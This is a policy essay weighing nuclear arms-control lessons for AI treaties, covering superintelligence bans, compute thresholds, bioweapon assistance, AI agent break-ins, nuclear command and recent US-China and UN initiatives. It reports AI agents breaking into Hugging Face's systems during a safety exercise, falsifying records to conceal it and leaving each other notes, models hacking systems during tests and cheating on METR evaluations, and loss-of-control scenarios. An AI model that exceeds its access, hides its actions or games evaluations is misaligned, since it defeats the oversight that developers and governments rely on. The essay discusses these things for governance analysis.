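The American writer Jonathan Schell made a bolder reply in *The Abolition* (1984), treating the ability to rebuild weapons as a safeguard. If disarmament failed, governments could rearm, and Peace Calendar's review explains that he offered this to reassure military planners that they had a way out. A country that considered cheating would also know that its rivals could soon have weapons too. In a later book, quoted in Mike the Mad Biologist's *Sunday Sermon* (2007), Schell wrote that the surviving know-how would be "as much a source of reassurance as it would be of ...".

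Schell and Schelling described the same world but disagreed about how it would feel to live in it. Much depends on warning time. Suppose two countries each need 60 days to rebuild their first weapons. If inspectors catch one of them on day 10, the other can start rebuilding only ten days behind, and it has 50 days to negotiate, impose sanctions or bomb the factory with conventional weapons before the cheat is armed. If inspectors notice only on day 55, the cheat could have a monopoly for 55 days. If the cheat has hidden finished warheads, there may be no warning at all. Drafters can improve the chance of catching a cheat in time by making rebuilding slower for everyone, for example by converting nuclear material into reactor fuel. But this makes any hidden material more valuable, because honest rivals would need longer to catch up.

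Schell admitted in *The Power of Abolition* that it might be impossible to stop a great power from breaking the agreement. If Russia did so, he wrote, other countries could do nothing about it except return to nuclear weapons. But he expected a united commitment by the nuclear powers to put huge pressure on any holdout. He also wanted governments to go "below zero" by taking further steps to strengthen the new order after the last warhead was gone.

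Abolitionists also question whether cheating would be worth it. Bollfrass argued in *Freezer Burn, Part II* that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but that countries win wars by defeating armies, and a handful of bombs is poorly suited to that. A disarmed world would also have conventional forces prepared to respond quickly. Japan's surrender within days of the bombing of Nagasaki is some evidence against this view, although historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed and how much the Soviet attack did. A government threatened with a few bombs might well give in without waiting to see whether they could win the war.

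Müller's main objection is that Schelling imagined a world without nuclear weapons but with everything else as it is now, including the rivalries. Governments that thought a major war was likely would never give up their last weapons. They would stop at 50, 100 or several hundred. To reach zero, they would have to reduce their arsenals in small steps that each made them feel safer, and settle their main disputes along the way. South Africa is a small example. It dismantled its six nuclear weapons around 1990, as the wars on its borders were ending, and has not rebuilt them.

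This explains how zero could be stable when governments reach it but not why it would stay stable. Relations can worsen afterwards, as they did for the five European states that joined the landmine ban and then left it. And if good relations come first, they may be the main reason for the peace. Hellman similarly wrote in a later essay, *Nuclear War*, that even eliminating every nuclear weapon would not end the danger, because people could build new ones and would be under great pressure to do so in a war. Luebkemeier (2025) calls a world without nuclear weapons a mirage for the same reason, though he thinks countries might one day stop relying on nuclear deterrence.

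Neither policy, then, removes the risk, so the comparison must also include how bad the catastrophe would be. A war between countries with thousands of warheads could kill hundreds of millions of people within hours. Disarmed countries would start a war with no warheads, though they might build and use a few after some weeks. Suppose abolition tripled the annual risk of nuclear use from 1 to 3 per cent but cut the likely deaths from 300 million to three million. Expected deaths would fall from three million a year to 90,000. These figures are invented, and a long war would give both sides time to build more warheads, but they illustrate how abolition could save lives even if Schelling is right about the temptation to rebuild. If a weapon were so destructive that the first one built could end civilisation, abolition would not limit the deaths in this way, and the choice would depend almost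 entirely on how well a ban prevented anyone from building it.

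## Which target suits which frontier AI hazard

A warhead has one purpose, but an AI model that helps a hospital plan its operations may also be able to help a thief break into the hospital's computers. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and notes that critics of the comparison often make this objection. They add that software is hard to detect and that private companies do much of the development. Governments may therefore need a different target for each danger that AI poses. Four of the most serious differ widely on the points that mattered in earlier treaties:

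| | Losing control of a superintelligence | AI help with biological or chemical weapons | Break-ins by AI agents | AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can inspectors define and observe it?** | Only through stand-ins such as training computation | The weapons, yes; help with them, only roughly | Yes, though sometimes late | The rule is clear, but outsiders cannot check the software |
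| **Could one breach be catastrophic?** | Yes, if nobody can regain control | Yes for a contagious disease, much less so for a chemical | Possibly, but people can repair most of the damage | Yes |
| **Does it exist already?** | No | Partly, and experts dispute how much | Yes | No known AI has launch authority |
| **Who must join?** | At first the United States, China and the makers of advanced chips | Every country whose developers could publish a capable model | Above all the countries whose companies run the agents | The nine nuclear-armed states |
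| **What would people give up by having none?** | Possibly very large benefits | Some medical research and teaching | Many useful agents | Very little |

### Losing control of a superintelligence

A total ban is easiest to achieve before anyone has the banned technology. No artificial superintelligence (ASI) exists, so no country would have to destroy one, no company would have to stop selling one, and nobody could have hidden one before the ban. Similarly, most states without nuclear weapons accepted a total ban on acquiring them, while the nuclear-armed states kept theirs. If an ASI could permanently escape human control, it would also be impossible to correct the failure afterward. Prevention therefore suits ASI better than a quota, provided ASI is as dangerous as its opponents believe.

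A ban on ASI alone would deprive nobody of anything until someone could build it. Adding a safety margin would affect people immediately, because a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop developers from training new models of a kind that people already use every day. That loss might seem acceptable if ASI were three years away, but if it were 30 years away, people would go without these new models for decades with little gain in safety.

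Few states would have to join at first. Besides the United States and China, the most important would be Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and a few other countries whose companies make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Some works Hatz reviews compare controls on these chips with those on the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. The comparison is useful, but it is inexact because bomb-grade uranium has few other uses, while the same chips can also forecast the weather or run a chatbot.

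The American lead in AI could be a bigger obstacle than the number of members. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. China might similarly object to an AI treaty that left the United States with more chips and better models. The MIRI agreement is meant to avoid this objection by putting both countries under the same limits and giving each a veto, but it would not make them equal.

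Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, suggest deterrence. Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", each power could sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through ASI, and the threat would discourage such attempts. This would be a form of prevention that requires no treaty. But a government would have to discover the rival's project in time, and the rival might interpret the sabotage as the start of a war.

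People who know the technology well still disagree about the premise. In September 2026 the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who works on safety there, put the chance above 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Others accept much of the warning but do not call for a ban. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He wanted researchers to leave their "default path" and build technology that gives people more autonomy, the American broadcaster VOA reports. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and demanded a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

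Some campaigners want to ban a step on the way to ASI. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls for every country to license AI developers and halt the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement. This is a mixed target, and what it bans is closer to the real danger than a FLOP threshold is. But AI systems already help build their successors, so a ban would have to stop something companies do every day. Drafters would also have to define where help ends and self-improvement begins. A model that finds an error in a programmer's training code has contributed to the next model, though few people would want to ban that.

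### How fast a limit on computation wears out

As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold allows increasingly capable models. Scher and colleagues estimated a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a given amount of computation is as effective after three years as 3³ = 27 times that amount was at the start. With a sixfold improvement each year, the multiple is 6³ = 216.

Published estimates of the yearly improvement vary widely. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a likely range of five to 14 months. That is an improvement of 2.8-fold a year, with a range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Some other estimates are close to sixfold. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would wear out at very different speeds across this range:

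| Improvement each year | Gain after three years | Computation that a 10²⁴ FLOP run would then be worth | Limit needed to hold ability steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.8-fold** | About 6 times | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| **3-fold** | 27 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| **6-fold** | 216 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a developer who obeyed the MIRI agreement's compute limit could, after three years, train a model that would have required more than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, governments would have to lower the limit below 10²² FLOP over the same period to offset the gains, and the agreement requires no approval for training runs that small.

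Small clusters would become a problem too. Under the MIRI agreement, anyone could keep 16 H100 chips unregistered, and those chips need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Once training methods are 100 times more efficient, the same chips could get the same result in about a week. Methods would improve that much in a little over four years if their efficiency grows threefold a year, or in about two and a half years if it grows sixfold a year.

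Supporters of a ban reply that governments can lower the limit and restrict research. The estimates come from years when companies spent billions of dollars on experiments and copied one another's results, so progress would probably slow under a ban. If the yearly improvement fell to 1.3-fold, the same amount of computation would do only 2.2 times as much after three years. Some improvements also work best in very large training runs, which the limit would forbid. This is a good answer to the claim that thresholds are useless, but it relies on lowering the limit and restricting research, so a fixed threshold alone would not prevent ASI for long.

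Research is harder to police than chips, however. The philosopher Toby Ord, also covered in Hatz's review, documents how Soviet spies stole secrets from the American bomb project during the Second World War, and he expects important ideas about AI to leak even from laboratories with similar security. Each cut in the limit would also affect additional harmless models and small data centres, so later cuts would be harder to enforce than the first.

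Training computation also doesn't account for improvements made after training. Developers can improve a finished model's results with little or no further training by giving it better tools or letting it work longer on each problem. Governments could also limit the computation used to run models, but inspectors would then have to monitor the ordinary use of AI.

### Measuring ability directly

Because of these problems, many people would prefer a treaty that responds to what a system can do. In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an international institution that would "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, does not specify any thresholds, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*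 (2026) points out.

It would be hard to choose a measure, as one of the best-known shows. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR put the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR said none of these figures was robust.

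The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If a treaty required developers to stop at 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below or far above the limit depending on the scoring method. Its owner could cite the low official figure and a rival government the high one. It is still reasonable to score in more than one way, because a model that cheats has not done the task but may have needed considerable skill to cheat, and that skill could be dangerous.

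Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to predict. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that Anthropic's Claude broke into three companies' systems during tests because a configuration error had given it internet access.

Rough measurements are still useful if the consequences of an error are small. If a high score meant that outside experts would examine the model for 30 days, a mistaken score would delay the developer by a month. If the same score meant a permanent ban, the developer would have good reason to contest every point, and governments would need a far more reliable test than any they have now. Measures of ability therefore suit a reduction target, in which governments increase scrutiny by degrees, better than they suit a ban.

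### Biological and chemical weapons

States have already banned chemical and biological weapons completely. The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids members to assist, encourage or induce "anyone" to make chemical weapons, so a government that knowingly offered the public a model for designing nerve agents would breach it. A new ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, the first level of co-operation in Amodei's plan, would partly repeat these rules. It could add duties for developers, which the older treaties leave each government to set.

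A target of no help at all with misuse would be very hard to meet. A researcher who wants to make a vaccine needs to know how a virus infects cells, and so does someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous. A model that refused every question about poisons would be little use to a doctor treating a poisoned child. Help is also a matter of degree, since even a textbook provides some. Developers can train models to refuse the most dangerous requests and can watch for users who keep trying, but these measures will stop only some of the misuse.

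Several partial measures can together greatly reduce the risk that someone uses AI to make a biological weapon, but the remaining risk may still be too high if a single success could start a pandemic. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people a year seriously try to get a model's help with such a weapon, and its safeguards stop 99 per cent of them. If each of the ten who get through has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in the laboratory, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent a year. Safeguards that stop 99.9 per cent would cut this to 1 per cent, and making materials harder to buy could cut it further.

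Chemical weapons are less dangerous in this respect, because a poison does not spread from person to person. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult had trained chemists and plenty of money, but it also tried to make biological weapons and failed, which suggests that practical skill was a serious barrier. Experts disagree about how far AI lowers that barrier. Someone can use a model to learn a procedure and troubleshoot it, but still has to do the work by hand.

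A target of zero makes sense for publishing the most dangerous models, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine AI companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. In it, developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", which means altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They also want to preserve the benefits of open models for research, and they do not promise to withhold any model.

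A treaty could set a mixed target by forbidding developers to publish a model shown to be capable of giving substantial help with a biological weapon, while allowing them to offer it under supervision. Like the eradication of polio, this would need almost every country to take part, because one company anywhere could make such a model available to everyone. More countries would matter as training became cheaper.

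Other safeguards work regardless of which AI model a person uses. Many companies that make DNA to order already check whether a customer has asked for DNA from a dangerous organism. Governments could make these checks compulsory, and researchers would lose little more than time.

### Break-ins by AI agents

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that this hazard already exists. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems and falsified records to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA. CNA adds that the agents left notes for one another. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal, and Meta has disclosed that one of its models hacked another organisation during testing.

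If a treaty required zero break-ins, companies in several member states would be unable to comply from the start. The companies involved did not want these incidents, so a stricter promise alone would not have prevented them. Governments could instead require developers to isolate their tests, limit what each agent may do and report failures quickly. Because incidents are fairly common and people can repair most of the damage, states could learn from them, as they do from road accidents. They could also set a falling target for the annual number of serious incidents.

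That count would probably rise at first, because companies would report incidents they had previously kept quiet. Agents that falsify records may also hide some incidents. But a government that saw 40 serious incidents in one year and 10 in the next, under the same reporting rules, would have some evidence of progress.

Few people want to give up agents altogether to prevent this hazard. Companies sell them to write software and do office work, and defenders can use them to find security flaws before attackers do. Governments are also unlikely to give up their own cyberattacks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, according to VOA. The United States and China share an interest in stopping the accidents, but each may want to keep the ability to attack.

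Some outcomes still call for a firm prohibition. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals or a national power grid could kill many people, and a large swarm of agents could attack thousands of targets at once. Governments could ban specific practices that make such an outcome more likely, such as testing an agent's hacking ability on a computer connected to the internet. An auditor could check compliance fairly easily. The ban would not stop an agent that escaped its test environment on its own, so developers would also need other safeguards.

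The law is also unclear about who is responsible. The Budapest Convention of 2001, the main treaty on computer crime, requires members to outlaw intentionally entering a computer system without permission. When an AI agent does this against its developer's wishes, there may be no person who intended it. At a summit in Barbados in November, an interviewer asked the prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She said yes, and that buyers must be able to cut off a model in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Rules on compensation would give developers a reason to prevent incidents without requiring anyone to define an acceptable number of them.

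### Nuclear command

Prevention suits the hazard of an AI system deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. A ban would be easy to write, only nine states would have to accept it, and no government is known to have given an AI this power. A single breach could kill millions of people. Inspectors could not check compliance, because no nuclear power would let a rival read the software in its command system. But states would lose very little by complying, and each has an interest in doing so whatever the others do, because its leaders have their own reasons to keep control.

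That interest is strong but has limits. A government that feared a surprise attack on its leaders might want a machine that could retaliate after they were dead. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for roughly this purpose, although according to most accounts officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch.

The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use them. Russia, which has the largest stockpile, was not part of either agreement.

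AI could also contribute to a nuclear war without having the power to launch weapons. It might analyse satellite images, report an attack or recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might follow its advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported that five American missiles were on their way, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning false.

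A more accurate system can make such an accident more likely if people trust it too much. Suppose a warning system gives two false alarms a year and officers believe 1 per cent of them. They will act on a false alarm about once every 50 years. A better system gives only one false alarm a year, but officers trust it more and believe 5 per cent of its false alarms. They will act on one about once every 20 years.

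A ban on AI in all this work would be hard to define, since ordinary software already helps process radar and satellite signals. It might also remove tools that could spot a false alarm. Governments can only reduce this part of the danger, for example by keeping independent sensors, training officers to question the AI's output and giving leaders more time to decide. They could combine these measures with the ban on AI making launch decisions.

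### What governments now aim at

The American government has started calling all AI "super intelligence" or "SI", a term President Trump prefers. Its agreements with China on "super intelligence" therefore cover today's AI and are not specifically about ASI. After Trump met Xi in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

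The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if American AI agents got into Chinese infrastructure by accident, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that this was not an attack. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other.

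Progress since September has been slow. In remarks released on 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He gave no start date for the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions and that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the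 talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored.

That understanding is preventive, because it rules out a type of decision. But it creates no known operative obligation, and its scope depends on what counts as "major". Later the same week, the United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons at the talks in Geneva. The two positions are compatible if Washington regards a single drone strike as a minor action, which would leave most uses of such weapons outside the understanding.

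On the trip, Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he added that people had to watch the technology and be careful with it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. Trump's position leaves room for deals between two governments but not for a treaty like the MIRI agreement, which would eventually need most of the world. Kyle Chan, another Brookings researcher, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

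Other governments have mostly chosen reduction. In September, 22 leaders called for compulsory tests before companies release their models, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. Neither the United States nor China signed the call. In the Paris Declaration, signatories promise common methods for evaluating frontier models, early warnings and protection for whistleblowers. The developers among them also promise to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training, but the text does not specify when they must use them. The French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

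Bessent took part in the Paris talks, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but the United States was not among the first signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta were not on the original list. French President Emmanuel Macron said that by 23 November the declaration had the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He wants companies to have to accept its principles before they can sell in a country's market. That would make staying outside expensive, as the ozone protocol's trade rules did.

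The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made the broadest proposal at the Barbados summit on 23 November. He asked governments to start talks on a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted it within a year, by late 2027. Guterres said the purpose was not to stop innovation, but that AI models must not evolve faster than people's ability to control their safety. Governments that took the second statement literally could use it to justify a slowdown.

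| Initiative | What it would do | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| **US-China dialogue** | Hold talks on risks and benefits | Neither, unless the talks lead to an agreement |
| **US-China incident channel** | Give prompt notice of serious incidents | Reduction of the danger that follows an incident |
| **Trump-Xi military understanding** | Keep AI from taking major military action by itself | Prevention, with no published duty |
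| **Trump's position on global rules** | Keep worldwide regulation away from AI | Neither |
| **Call by 22 leaders** | Test models, share incident reports and consider a new institution | Reduction |
| **Paris Declaration** | Evaluate models, report incidents and build shutdown mechanisms | Reduction |
| **Guterres's framework** | Agree on safety measures and independent oversight | Reduction |

These initiatives deal mainly with present dangers, such as break-ins and misuse, for which reduction is the realistic aim. None of them would ban ASI or cap the computation used in training. They would help with ASI only indirectly, by giving governments experience in inspecting AI companies and reporting failures to one another.

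Military contacts between Washington and Beijing have also grown. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in early November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders covered nuclear risk reduction, among other subjects. In early December, Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, for the fourth time in 2026. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the 2027 date.
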